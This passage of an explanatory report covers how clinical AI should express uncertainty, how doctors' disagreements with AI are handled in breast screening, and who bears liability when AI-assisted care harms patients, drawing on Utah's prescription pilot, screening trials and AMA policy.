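| **Renewals sent without review** | 800 | 800 |
| **Wrong renewals among them** | 800 × 2% = 16 | 800 × 7% = 56 |
| **Requests passed to a doctor** | 200 | 200 |

The doctor sees the same 200 requests either way, so her own work doesn't reveal the 40 extra errors. Spot checks might, but a 5% sample of the 800 renewals contains only 40. Even at 93% accuracy, there is a 22% chance that the sample includes no more than one error, which would be normal for a model that was right 98% of the time. Reviewers would need several months of samples to be sure, and they would have to recognise every error they saw.

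As well as being calibrated, a model must be less confident about the requests it is more likely to get wrong. A model that is right 95% of the time and gives every request a confidence of 95% is perfectly calibrated, but a threshold would let through either every request or none.

The right threshold depends on the harm a wrong renewal could do. Let *p* be the model's calibrated confidence, *H* the average cost of a wrong renewal and *R* the cost of a doctor's review. If the doctor would catch any error, letting the AI act alone is worthwhile only when the expected harm is smaller than the cost of the review:

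(1 − *p*) × *H* < *R*, which is the same as *p* > 1 − *R* ÷ *H*

Suppose a review costs $5. If a wrongly renewed allergy tablet does $100 of harm on average, the confidence threshold for renewing without review is 95%. If a wrong renewal of apixaban, a blood thinner on Doctronic's list, does $5,000 of harm, the threshold is 99.9%. A single threshold for all 192 drugs would be too strict for some and too lax for others.

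Utah's contract requires the software to call a doctor when a case's complexity exceeds "predetermined safety thresholds", when information conflicts, or when the patient may have a complication from the drug, but it sets no figure for any of these. Choosing a figure means deciding how much harm is acceptable to save doctors' time. Only 5.3% of the prescribers LaRocco and colleagues surveyed wanted the AI company to set the threshold.

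### Why the AI is unsure

Two requests can call for different responses even when the model is 60% confident about both. One patient might do equally well on either of two migraine drugs, as trials favour neither. This uncertainty is aleatoric, which means it lies in the case itself, and more training data would not remove it. Another patient might have a rare metabolic disorder that hardly appears in the training data. That uncertainty is epistemic, which means it comes from gaps in what the model has learned, and more data would reduce it.

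One way to separate the two is to train several models and compare their answers. Suppose two models each estimate the probability *p* that a drug will suit a patient. If both answer 50%, they agree that the case is a toss-up. If one answers 95% and the other 5%, the average is still 50%, but at least one of them is badly wrong. A standard formula splits the total uncertainty into an aleatoric and an epistemic part:

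*m*(1 − *m*) = average of *p*(1 − *p*) + variance of *p*, where *m* is the average of the models' answers

For the first pair, this gives 0.25 = 0.25 + 0, so all the uncertainty is aleatoric. For the second, it gives 0.25 = 0.0475 + 0.2025, so most of the uncertainty is epistemic. The method can fail because models trained on the same records may have the same gaps and give the same wrong answer.

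A single confidence score can hide epistemic uncertainty. Maximin Lange and his colleagues at King's College London and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology noticed that language models gave confident recommendations for patients in circumstances the models had never been trained on. Lange says in Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026) that the confidence score was the same as for a textbook case.

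Missing patient information is a separate and common problem in prescribing. Levothyroxine, a thyroid drug on Doctronic's list, cannot be used safely without blood tests. The AI asks patients about these tests, but researchers quoted by Nonalgorithmic found nothing in public documents showing that it can see the results. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," they write. The AI could therefore renew a prescription with high confidence because a patient wrongly remembers a result as normal. In May 2026 the state examined, in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), whether to make the pilot conditional on access to patients' existing health records.

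Each cause calls for a different display:

| Why the AI is unsure | What the clinician needs to see |
|---|---|
| The evidence doesn't favour one treatment | The competing options and the case for each |
| The model has seen few similar patients | The patient's data and a notice that the AI has no sound basis for a recommendation |
| A fact about the patient is missing | Which fact it is, and how to get it |

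Real cases can mix these causes. İlgen, Tolias and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics*, point out that laboratory studies of a rare mutation may not exist, in which case a better model can only summarise the same incomplete evidence.

### Conformal prediction

Software can also express uncertainty by returning a set of possible answers that contains the right one at a guaranteed rate, such as 90%. The method is called conformal prediction, and it works with almost any model:

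1. Take past cases that the model was not trained on and for which doctors have established the right answer.
2. Score each case as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer, so that a high score means the model did badly.
3. Find the cut-off that covers 90% of the scores, with a small upward correction because the number of cases is limited.
4. For a new patient, include every answer whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

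With 99 past renewals, the cut-off is the 90th-lowest score. If that is 0.80, the set includes every answer with a probability of at least 20%. Suppose the model gives a new patient 70% for "renew", 22% for "renew after a blood test" and 8% for "refuse". The set contains the first two answers, so the doctor can see that the open question is whether to require a blood test first.

The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, though a poor model will return sets too large to be useful. But it requires new patients to resemble the past patients used to compute the cut-off, so a clinic that used young adults could not rely on it for nursing home residents.

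The guarantee also holds only on average across all patients. Suppose the method serves 900 patients with healthy kidneys and 100 with kidney disease, and the set contains the right answer for 846 of the first group and 54 of the second. That is 900 of 1,000 patients, as promised, but the set omits the right answer for nearly half of those with kidney disease. The clinic could compute a separate cut-off for kidney patients if it had enough of them, but not for every combination of age, illness and drug, let alone for one individual.

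If the AI acts alone whenever its set has only one answer, it may be wrong in more than 10% of those cases, because the 90% rate is an average over all cases. In 1,000 cases, for example, it might return 600 single answers, 90 of them wrong, and 400 larger sets, 10 of which omit the right answer. The overall rate is still 90%, but the AI is wrong in 15% of the cases it handles alone.

### What prescribers want from the AI

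*The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco and colleagues, June 2026) tests some of these ideas in a survey of 136 US clinicians with the authority to prescribe, three quarters of them physicians. Few supported AI that prescribes without a clinician's sign-off. Support was highest, at 23.5%, for refills of low-risk drugs for patients without complex conditions, and fell to 14% for those with complex conditions. It was 5% or less for refills of high-risk drugs and for all new prescriptions, including low-risk ones like Nolla's acne treatments.

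The researchers then described an AI that hands a case to a clinician when its calibrated confidence is too low. In response, 67.4% of respondents chose the strongest answer available, that they would not permit AI to prescribe without this mechanism. They would not necessarily permit it with the mechanism, because anyone opposed to AI prescribing in any form had no answer that fitted and may well have picked this one.

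Respondents also rated the safety of two AIs against one that never hands a case to a doctor, on a scale where 3 meant equally safe. They gave the calibrated AI 3.71 and the uncalibrated one 2.06, so they considered a badly calibrated safeguard less safe than none. That makes sense if the safeguard leads people to be less careful, but is otherwise strange, since even a poor threshold sends some cases to a doctor. The labels "calibrated" and "uncalibrated" may have influenced the ratings.

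The survey described the two kinds of uncertainty without naming them. When several drugs were defensible, 71.0% of prescribers wanted a summary of the options with the AI's relative confidence in each, and 15.3% wanted only the patient's data. When similar patients were rare in the training data, 46.9% wanted only the patient's data and 36.9% wanted the options. LaRocco and colleagues argue that the AI should make no recommendation in the second case, to guard against automation bias. This was the most common preference among their respondents, though fewer than half chose it.

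Finally, respondents read four scenarios in which a patient had a serious reaction to a drug the AI had prescribed:

| | AI's confidence was low | AI's confidence was high |
|---|---|---|
| **AI did not show its confidence or call a clinician** | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
| **AI did both, and the clinician agreed and recorded why** | Scenario 3 | Scenario 4 |

Respondents rated the responsibility of five parties from 0 to 5. On average, they held the organisations (the AI company, the regulator and the health system) more responsible than the individuals (the clinician and the patient) in all four scenarios. The evidence of a difference was weakest when the AI was uncertain and had called the clinician. The average for individuals understates how responsible respondents held the clinician, because it includes the patient, whom they rated least responsible in every scenario.

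The AI's confidence made a small difference. When the AI had called the clinician, respondents gave the clinician 0.16 points less responsibility if the AI had been highly confident. When the AI had not called the clinician, they gave the AI company 0.29 points more responsibility if the AI had been highly confident. Both comparisons were exploratory.

LaRocco and colleagues conclude that clinicians accept more liability when the AI communicates its uncertainty. Their scenarios can't establish this, because the clinician who saw the AI's confidence had also reviewed and approved the prescription. Most people would hold her more responsible for reviewing and approving it, whether or not she saw a confidence score.

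The researchers recruited through email lists, and most respondents came from one university-associated hospital system. The researchers expect some bias towards negative views. The survey also recorded clinicians' stated preferences, not what helps them decide well, and clinicians have a stake in where blame falls. One respondent wrote, "If providers are taking liability, they should be compensated."

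LaRocco and colleagues acknowledge that an AI that met all the paper's conditions would resemble closely supervised decision support more than an autonomous prescriber. They consider the objection that regulators could keep patients safe by restricting what the AI may do, and reply that the AI would still need some signal for each decision to determine when it should stop. The objection has force for Nolla's short list of acne treatments, where a wrong choice will seldom do serious damage, but much less for a list of 192 drugs that includes blood thinners.

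### Teaching a model to ask questions

Lange and his colleagues developed BODHI (Balanced, Open-minded, Diagnostic, Humble and Inquisitive), a framework meant to make language models express doubt more usefully. It was published in *BMJ Health & Care Informatics* in March 2026. A model using it presents several possible diagnoses, treats its reasoning as probabilistic, and asks the clinician for the information that would narrow them down. For a levothyroxine renewal, such a model might ask for the date and result of the last thyroid test. A doctor can act on that request more easily than on a score of 60%.

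Managed Healthcare Executive reports that BODHI raised one model's rate of asking an appropriate clarifying question from less than 8% to 97%, and another's from zero to about 74%. The researchers have tested it only on written cases, and the results don't show that clinicians make better decisions when models ask more questions. If a model asks a question about almost every patient, its questions may also stop helping clinicians identify unusual patients, and busy clinicians could start dismissing the questions as nurses dismiss repeated sepsis alerts.

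A doctor who receives one fluent answer doesn't learn what the second most likely diagnosis was, which is a good reason to want models to keep several diagnoses open. But when Marc Succi and colleagues tested 21 language models on 29 written cases, the models were often much better at naming the final diagnosis than at keeping a broad list of possibilities along the way.

### Whether displayed uncertainty improves decisions

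The traffic lights that rated each of ChatGPT's recommendations seemed to help physicians. *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl et al., 2020) found that clinicians benefited more from seeing the AI's probability for each possible diagnosis than from seeing similar images with known diagnoses. But faulty AI misled clinicians at every level of experience, including experts, so showing probabilities can do harm when they are wrong.

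Other experiments found no benefit, even when people used the scores sensibly. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked members of the public to predict people's incomes with an AI's help. Participants who saw the AI's confidence relied on it more when it was confident and less when it wasn't, but their predictions were no more accurate overall. The researchers suggested that to correct the AI, people may need knowledge it lacks. When the AI is unsure about a renewal request, a doctor can often get this knowledge by opening the patient's record or phoning the patient, but a doctor who sees only what the AI saw may do no better than the participants.

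Sets of answers have had mixed results too. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) compared them with ordinary displays of the AI's top answers. On easy images, people who saw the sets were no more accurate, and sometimes less. On images unlike those in the training data, the sets helped somewhat, particularly when they were small. This pattern supports showing a set only when the AI is unsure, though the participants were not clinicians. More options can also worsen doctors' decisions. In the sepsis treatment experiment, doctors did worse with a list of treatments to avoid than with a single recommendation.

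### A confidence score as evidence

If a patient is harmed, a recorded confidence score could help either side. A doctor who overrode advice marked 55% can point to the low score. If she followed the advice and it was wrong, the patient's lawyer can argue that she had been warned. A score of 98% would support her if she followed the advice and make an override harder to defend.

Mock jurors became more lenient towards radiologists in the brain bleed case when they learned the AI's general error rates. This evidence is only indirect, because the jurors did not see a score for the individual scan.

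Thresholds also concentrate the risk in the cases sent to the doctor. In the renewal example, she receives the 200 requests that the AI was least sure about. If its advice on them is right 80% of the time and she follows all of it, 40 will be wrong, and each will have a record showing that the AI was unsure. The score protects her better if the record also shows how she responded to it. An entry such as "AI unsure because no recent thyroid test; test ordered; 30-day supply given" describes a careful decision even if the patient later comes to harm.

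Under a clause in Utah's contract, the state will not act against the licence of a doctor who is merely the named prescriber for the AI's renewals and has no direct contact with the patient or another clinician. The clause does not cover a doctor who takes over an uncertain case and phones the patient, although she needs it less because she is practising in the ordinary way. The clause does not affect lawsuits.

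LaRocco and colleagues propose dividing liability according to the cause of the uncertainty. If the case was ambiguous and the clinician made the final choice, responsibility would rest more naturally with her. If the patient was unlike those the model was trained on and the model's calibration failed to reveal this, responsibility would fall more plausibly on the developer. The idea is attractive because each party would answer for what it controls. But the developer's own software would assign the labels, and the developer would have a financial reason to prefer "ambiguous case" to "unfamiliar patient", so someone independent would have to audit them.

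Confidence records could also help patients sue the maker. Plaintiffs have struggled to name a specific defect in software, and poor calibration is a defect that an expert can measure. One wrong renewal at 98% confidence doesn't show poor calibration, because a calibrated model is wrong in 2% of such cases. Over 800 such renewals, a calibrated model would make 16 errors, give or take about four, so 56 errors could hardly be due to chance. The patient would need the records of all 800 to show this. Utah's contract requires Doctronic to log every decision point and keep the log available for review, but exempts the company from the usual telehealth duty to keep medical records and make them available to patients.

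## Breast screening: disagreement between readers as a routine step

A doctor who can see how unsure the AI is may look more closely and still disagree with it. Most hospitals have no set procedure for handling such disagreement, but breast screening has one that predates the AI. In many European programmes, two people read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), and someone else decides when they differ. Disagreement is a normal part of the workflow and is settled without blame.

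### Two readings and an arbitration

The NHS invites women aged 50 to 70 for a mammogram every three years. Two readers, who may be radiologists or specially trained radiographers, each decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. If they disagree, a further reader or a panel decides, which is called arbitration. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) covers two London centres with different rules. One arbitrates only disagreements, while the other also arbitrates cases that both readers want to recall. In the German screening unit described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026), two readers and a programme director discuss suspicious cases in a consensus meeting.

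European guidelines recommend double reading, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, but services differ on whether the second reader may see the first reader's opinion. Lisa Hackney and her colleagues surveyed 49 British units and recommended that the second reader not see it, because separate opinions best show how each reader performs (summarised in *Symposium Mammographicum Conference 2021*).

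At the London centre that arbitrates only disagreements, the two human readers differed on 891 of 23,019 women (3.9%). A reader who is overruled in arbitration has therefore done nothing unusual. The file contains both opinions and the decision, and no supervisor has to approve the disagreement first. Disagreement triggers arbitration as part of the normal screening procedure, whereas a nurse who doubts a sepsis alert has to depart from procedure.

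There is also good reason not to treat a reader overruled at arbitration as careless. Warren and colleagues had new pairs of readers arbitrate old cases, using the original two human opinions. The new pairs would have missed 26 of the 352 cancers that the screening services had found. Readers may take less care in a study than with live patients, but two qualified readers can evidently both judge a cancer harmless.

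### Three places for the AI

AI can replace the second reader. If it disagrees with the human reader, the case goes to arbitration as before. This arrangement appeals to the NHS because Britain has 30% fewer clinical radiologists than it needs. A UK trial with 700,000 women at 30 sites is now testing it (Yesil, 2026, *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*).

AI can also do triage, where its score determines how many people read each mammogram. This saves work but leads to fewer disagreements between readers, because only one person reads the low-scoring scans. If that person misses a cancer, no colleague has had the chance to object.

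The third option is to use the software as a safety net. Two people read the mammogram as usual, and the software then flags some of the women they were not going to recall, so that somebody looks again. This can only add to the cancers found, but it also adds work. If the reviewers dismiss a flag and the woman later turns out to have cancer, there is a record that the AI flagged her.

### The MASAI trial

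The largest randomised evidence comes from the MASAI trial in Sweden, which tested AI triage. The software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The radiologists could also see what the software had marked. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

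*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results for nearly 106,000 women. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that are found before the next round or within two years of the last one. The table adds figures for cancers found and workload from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper. The recall rates come from *Augmentation or erosion?*, which summarises an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women.

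| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women** | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| **Interval cancers, per 1,000 women** | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| **Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening caught)** | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| **Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared)** | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| **Women recalled (interim analysis)** | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| **Reading workload** | 44% lower | – |

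The trial was designed to show that AI would not make interval cancers appreciably more common, and it did. The 12% reduction in these cancers could be due to chance. The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant, and radiologists achieved it with little more than half the reading.

The benefit of finding the extra cancers is less clear. Screening with AI found 1.4 more per 1,000 women, but the number appearing between screening rounds fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. The others might have been found at a later screening, or might never have caused symptoms. The expert panel thinks the benefit is real because most of the extra cancers were invasive, though they were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Longer follow-up should show whether the panel is right.

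MASAI provides little evidence on how radiologists handle disagreement with the AI, because they read with its marks in front of them and the published results do not include a count of the marks they rejected. Studies that keep the AI's opinion separate from the radiologists' are more useful for this question.

### When only the AI raises a concern

*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of AI as a safety net in a working NHS service in Aberdeen. The readers and arbiters finished their normal work without seeing the AI's results. The software then released the cases that it would have recalled but they had not, and two or three arbiters reviewed them. In Germany, Lehnen and colleagues used a different program as a third reader and sent the cases it flagged to the consensus meeting.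 The German figures for AI-only flags in this table are the differences between the totals with and without the software.

| | Aberdeen | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| **Women screened** | 10,889 | 15,356 |
| **Flagged only by the AI** | 1,345 | 861 |
| **Recalled after human review** | 55 | 149 |
| **Cancers found among them** | 11 | 10 |
| **Flags dismissed** | 1,290 (96%) | 712 (83%) |

In both places the AI led to about 10% more cancers being found, but recalls also rose, by 11% in Aberdeen and 22% in Germany. Four of the 11 Aberdeen cancers had already been through ordinary arbitration, so several people had reviewed them and decided against recall.

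In the German results, all nine invasive cancers that only the AI found were of a relatively slow-growing type. The AI missed 13 cancers that human readers caught, four of them triple-negative, an aggressive kind. A service that followed the AI whenever it disagreed with human readers would have found some extra cancers but missed others that were, on the whole, more dangerous.

The Aberdeen arbiters recorded why they dismissed each flag. In 53.6% of cases they saw no notable change from earlier mammograms, and in 30.2% the marked area looked benign. Calcified blood vessels accounted for 7.0%, and most of the rest were surgical scars, areas that doctors had already investigated, or places where the arbiters could see nothing. Of the reviews, 63% took no more than 30 seconds.

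An obvious case needs only about half a minute, but that would sound bad in court. The recorded reasons would help the doctors there, because an expert witness can check a reason such as "no change since the last mammogram" against the images.

The three-year follow-up of the 1,290 women is not complete, so nobody yet knows how many of them had cancer. Without those results, it is unclear whether the dismissals reflected excellent judgement or a harmful prejudice against software.

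The Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD gives some reason to suspect prejudice against AI flags. According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, readers at the consensus meeting recalled 14.2% of women flagged by one radiologist alone but only 4.6% of those flagged by the AI alone. Of the women recalled, 3.4% of the first group and 22% of the second had cancer. Per 1,000 flags, that is 142 recalls and about five detected cancers for the radiologist, and 46 recalls and about ten detected cancers for the AI. The readers seem to have demanded much stronger evidence before acting on an AI flag. They may still have been right to dismiss the other AI flags, because they may have picked out nearly all the real cancers, but only follow-up of the dismissed women can show whether they did.

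In an experiment in Strasbourg, extra scepticism towards the AI helped radiologists correct errors. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists received a first reading from either a colleague or an AI. The odds that they corrected a wrong reading were about twice as high when it came from the AI. They corrected more errors when they knew the source of the first reading (19.1%) than when they did not (13.6%). But they also dismissed 13 correct marks by the AI, and final accuracy was lower when the AI read first, because the AI raised more false alarms.

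### Cancers that arbitration dismissed

Warren and colleagues used old mammograms from 45,602 women whose health over the next 39 months was already known, so they could check the dismissals. They compared the two original human readers with the first reader paired with an AI from Google. Some Google staff were on the research team. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, arbitrated the cases under each centre's usual rules.

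After arbitration, the two arrangements performed about equally well. The arbiters overruled the AI on 2,307 of the 3,124 healthy women it had flagged for recall, sparing them needless tests. They also overruled it on 93 women who had cancer or later developed it, about one in 26 of the AI recalls they rejected.

Of those 93 cancers, the original screening had found 13. Another 28 were interval cancers, and 52 were found at the next screening round. AI might have led to an earlier diagnosis in these 80 cases. Before arbitration, the human or the AI had flagged 32.4% of all the interval cancers, while two human readers had flagged 15.4%. Arbitration reduced these figures to 8.8% and 5.9%, removing most of the AI's advantage.

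Counting all 93 as mistakes would be unfair. Experts had marked where the cancer was for 84 of the women, and in 36 of these cases the AI had marked the wrong place. An arbiter who saw healthy tissue where the AI had marked and dismissed the flag was right about that spot, even though the woman had cancer elsewhere in the breast. In 24 cases, however, the AI had marked only the cancer.

The display may have been part of the problem. The software drew boxes around suspicious areas but did not show a confidence value for each box, which Warren and colleagues suggest adding. The AI also did not use a woman's earlier mammograms, which were available for three quarters of the 93. Arbiters who knew this had a sensible reason to trust their own comparison with the earlier images, but in these cases it misled some of them.

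### How much arbitration AI creates

An AI and a human reader disagree more often than two human readers do. When the AI replaced the second reader, the arbitration rate rose from 3.9% to 9.4% at the centre that arbitrates only disagreements, and from 11.3% to 13.8% at the centre that also arbitrates recalls on which both readers agree.

Suppose a service screens 1,000 women a week. One reading takes about 59 seconds, a figure that de Vries and colleagues cite, and Warren and colleagues assume that an arbitration takes five times as much reader time, or nearly five minutes:

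| | Two human readers | One human and AI |
|---|---|---|
| **First and second readings** | 2,000 (32.8 hours) | 1,000 (16.4 hours) |
| **Disagreement rate** | 3.9% | 9.4% |
| **Arbitrations** | 39 (3.2 hours) | 94 (7.7 hours) |
| **Total reader time** | 36.0 hours | 24.1 hours |

The service saves about a third of its reading time even though arbitration more than doubles. Warren and colleagues estimate a slightly higher saving for this centre, at 36%. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a companion study, reports a saving of 32.1% across a larger group of NHS centres.

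More generally, let *h* be the share of cases that go to arbitration with two human readers, *a* the share with one human and the AI, and *k* the cost of an arbitration measured in single readings. Replacing the second reader saves time as long as:

*k* × (*a* − *h*) < 1

With *k* = 5, the arbitration rate could rise by up to 20 percentage points before the saving in hours disappeared. But in some services radiographers read mammograms and do not arbitrate, so AI would free radiographers' time and take up more time from radiologists, who are the ones in short supply. The table also leaves out the 8.7% of women whose images the AI could not process, for example because they had implants. These women would still need two human readers.

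### Defer, overrule or ask someone else

Arbitration is one way to handle disagreement, a problem that philosophers and ethicists have also taken up. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, divide the existing answers into three kinds and test each on an invented case. A 75-year-old arrives at an emergency department short of breath, and a scan shows a small blood clot in the lung. The patient has kidney disease and has previously bled from the gut. A well-tested AI recommends a full dose of blood thinners, but Dr Parker, an experienced doctor, would give no drug and watch the patient closely. Clinical guidelines do not settle which option to choose.

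One answer is that Dr Parker should defer. Bjerring and Busch argue that a doctor who cares about getting the answer right should align with a system that knows more, although they worry about what this does to patient-centred care. Grote and Berens take the milder view that deferring seems reasonable when a dermatologist and an algorithm are equally confident about a skin lesion, since the algorithm has probably learned from the opinions of several experts. Pozzi and colleagues object that researchers often exaggerate how well AI performs, and that accuracy is only part of a treatment decision. Dr Parker, unlike the AI, has talked to the patient, who is stable and afraid of bleeding again. The objection about exaggerated performance weakens as models improve, but the objection about treatment decisions holds however accurate the AI is, unless it gains access to what the patient says.

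Another answer is that the human should overrule the machine. Pozzi and colleagues find this view in guidance from bodies such as the World Health Organization, which wants clinicians to be able to override AI. They object that the guidance doesn't specify when a doctor should do so, and that a doctor who discards the advice loses whatever was useful in it. The advice might, for instance, lead Dr Parker to settle on a short course of blood thinners that she had not considered before. Their example of a harmful override is a 2015 rollercoaster crash at Alton Towers, where a person overruled a computerised safety system and five people were seriously injured. They note that there is little research on medical cases. The London study, published less than two weeks after their paper, provides 93 possible examples. But their objection is slightly unfair, because the guidance allows doctors to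 overrule AI without requiring them to do so every time, as Pozzi and colleagues acknowledge.

Kempt and Nagel, whose 2022 argument Pozzi and colleagues describe, give the answer closest to arbitration. Under their "rule of disagreement", a doctor owes the patient a second opinion from another doctor whenever the AI's diagnosis contradicts the doctor's own. They argue that two doctors can explain themselves to each other and share responsibility for the result, while an AI can do neither. The rule is attractive for a clinician in the double bind because she doesn't have to choose between accepting the AI's diagnosis and overruling it alone.

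Pozzi and colleagues raise practical objections. A patient with a clot may not be able to wait, and the second doctor may propose a third treatment, which adds to the disagreement. They also question the assumption that a second human will be free of the first one's blind spots. The London results support this doubt, because the arbiters there did what Kempt and Nagel ask and dismissed most of the additional early cancers the AI had flagged.

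Jongsma and Sand had given a different reply in 2022, arguing that if only disagreement calls for a second opinion, the AI becomes a confirmation machine, and nobody examines the cases in which doctor and AI agree and are both wrong. Such cases can be common in screening. For about two thirds of the interval cancers in the London study, neither the first reader nor the AI had recommended recalling the woman, though some of those tumours were probably invisible at the time. No service could send every agreed "normal" to arbitration, since these are around 90% of all mammograms and reviewing them would eliminate the saving. Checking a small random sample would be feasible and would at least show what the reader and the AI both tend to miss.

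### Sorting disagreements by type

Pozzi and colleagues propose to ask first what a disagreement is about. The doctor and the AI may have used different evidence, or given the same evidence different weight. They may agree on the facts and differ about which risks are acceptable. Each calls for something different:

| What they disagree about | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| **Which evidence to use** | The AI has not seen last time's mammogram | Check whether the missing evidence explains the flag |
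| **What the evidence means** | Both detect calcium deposits, and only the AI treats them as suspicious | Another reader, or a further test |
| **Which risk to accept** | Both see the clot, and they differ on whether bleeding is the greater danger | Ask the patient |

The last row is the most useful for a clinician, because neither a more accurate AI nor a panel of radiologists can determine how much a particular patient fears a bleed. If Dr Parker records that the patient understood both risks and chose monitoring, her decision no longer looks like a disagreement with the software in which she might be proved wrong.

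Pozzi and colleagues conclude that, because disagreements vary, medicine should not have a standard protocol for resolving them. That goes too far if clinicians are to have any protection, because a doctor who works out a new response each time can afterwards point only to her own judgement. Breast screening suggests a compromise, in which the protocol fixes who reviews the case next and what goes in the record, but not the decision. The Aberdeen arbiters' list of reasons was already a rough way of sorting disagreements by type, and it was evidently quick enough to use on 1,290 cases.

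### Wards and emergency departments

Several features of screening make arbitration easy. The women are mostly well, the image does not change, and the only question is whether to do more tests. There is also no hurry. In a trial run at 12 London sites, the first human reading typically came more than two days after the mammogram (Xi and Golden, 2026, *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*). By contrast, a patient with suspected sepsis can deteriorate within hours, and the nurse who doubts the alert is often the only person at the bedside.

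Having someone qualified available whenever a disagreement arises is probably a bigger obstacle than the number of disagreements. *Assessment of a combined musculoskeletal and chest deep learning-based detection solution* compared emergency doctors' readings of X-rays with radiologists' reports and found 172 discordant cases among 1,772 patients, or 9.7%. More than half of the patients in the study had no pair of reports to compare. If an AI disagreed with the doctors equally often, a department with 100 X-ray patients a day would have about ten disagreements to settle. At five minutes each, they would take less than an hour in total, but they would come at unpredictable times, some at three in the morning, and someone qualified would have to be free each time.

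Sepsis alerts would produce more disagreements. At the Boston-area hospitals, about 12% of stays led to a false alarm, so a hospital with 100 admissions a day could expect about 12 alerts that a careful nurse might want to reject, not counting repeat alerts about the same patient.

A hospital could separate what must happen now from what can wait for a second opinion. For example, when an alert fires for a dialysis patient, staff can take blood cultures at once while a doctor decides about the fluids. If nobody has time to arbitrate a disagreement, the hospital can leave it for a weekly review, like the one in the family doctor's clinic example. The review comes too late for the patient concerned, but it gives a court some evidence of what careful colleagues do with the same alert.

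Emergency departments could also have clinicians make their own assessment before looking at the AI's answer, a practice that made mock jurors more lenient towards a radiologist. This adds a few seconds to reading an X-ray. It is harder with a sepsis alert, because the nurse often looks at the patient in response to the alert and so has no earlier opinion to record. The software could instead prompt her to enter her bedside findings before it displays the recommended treatment.

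## Who should pay: the American Medical Association's proposal and the European rules

A second reader or a weekly review won't prevent every mistake, and when a mistake injures a patient, the law has to determine who pays. In autumn 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of doctors in the United States, proposed moving much of that cost from doctors to the companies that make AI and the institutions that require its use. The European Union has made it easier for patients to sue software makers but has left doctors' liability to national law.

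### What the AMA proposes

The AMA published an issue brief in October 2026 and adopted a policy in November. Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that the brief divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. According to Vaidya (2026) in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, the AMA mainly argues that physicians shouldn't have to be the safeguard against harm to patients from clinical AI when much of its development and deployment is outside their control.

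The November policy, which Bettelheim describes, asks for federal and state laws:

| Party | What the AMA wants |
|---|---|
| **Physicians** | No liability when an AI product injures a patient although the physician used it as intended |
| **AI companies** | Responsibility for the harm, adequate liability insurance, and disclosure of each product's limitations and performance data |
| **Hospitals, health systems, insurers and technology vendors** | Responsibility for harmful errors that result when they require a specific AI product |

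The AMA gives the example of software that makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, inputs the physician may have no way to verify. Jesse Ehrenfeld, a former AMA president, argued in an interview with TechNation that liability belongs with whoever can best reduce the risk, and that this will often be the developer, the vendor or the buyer. A company can test its model on thousands of patients with kidney disease, while a family doctor may see a handful in a month.

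Parts of the proposal repeat earlier AMA positions. According to Nashville Medical News' *AMA advances new principles to put AI into practice*, the AMA had already said that anyone who mandates the use of AI must bear "all applicable liability", and that developers of autonomous systems must accept liability for misdiagnosis. Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* reports that the AMA also wants AI tools to work at the direction of the treating physician. That policy is harder to reconcile with the shield, because physicians who insist on more control will find it harder to argue that they lacked it when something went wrong.

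The phrase "as intended" will matter a great deal because the company writes the instructions. If the instructions require the physician to check every recommendation against the patient's record, a physician who missed an error may not have used the product as intended, and the protection would not cover the physicians who need it. A legislature could prevent this by protecting any physician who made the checks that were practical in the time available. That is close to the ordinary negligence standard, though a statute could make it more predictable.

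The shield would also presumably not protect a physician who overruled correct AI advice, because the product would not have injured the patient. An earlier AMA brief on state legislation did raise the question of liability for the "use or non-use" of AI. Mock jurors judged physicians most harshly for rejecting correct advice, and a law that protected only those who followed the AI would give physicians another reason to defer to it. Legislators could avoid this by also protecting physicians who overrule the AI and record a reasonable clinical reason.

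### Why the AMA objects to indemnity clauses

In an indemnity clause, one party to a contract promises to cover the other's losses. Suppose a small practice buys diagnostic software under a contract that requires the practice to indemnify the company against "any claim arising from clinical use". A patient sues both, and a jury awards $1 million, assigning 60% of the fault to the company's model and 40% to the practice. The company pays the patient $600,000, then demands that sum and its legal fees from the practice, which ends up paying for everything although it was assigned only 40% of the fault.

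The practice's insurance may not help, because malpractice policies often exclude liabilities that a doctor takes on by contract. Courts in many states read indemnity clauses narrowly when a company seeks reimbursement for its own negligence, but they can still enforce a well-drafted clause.

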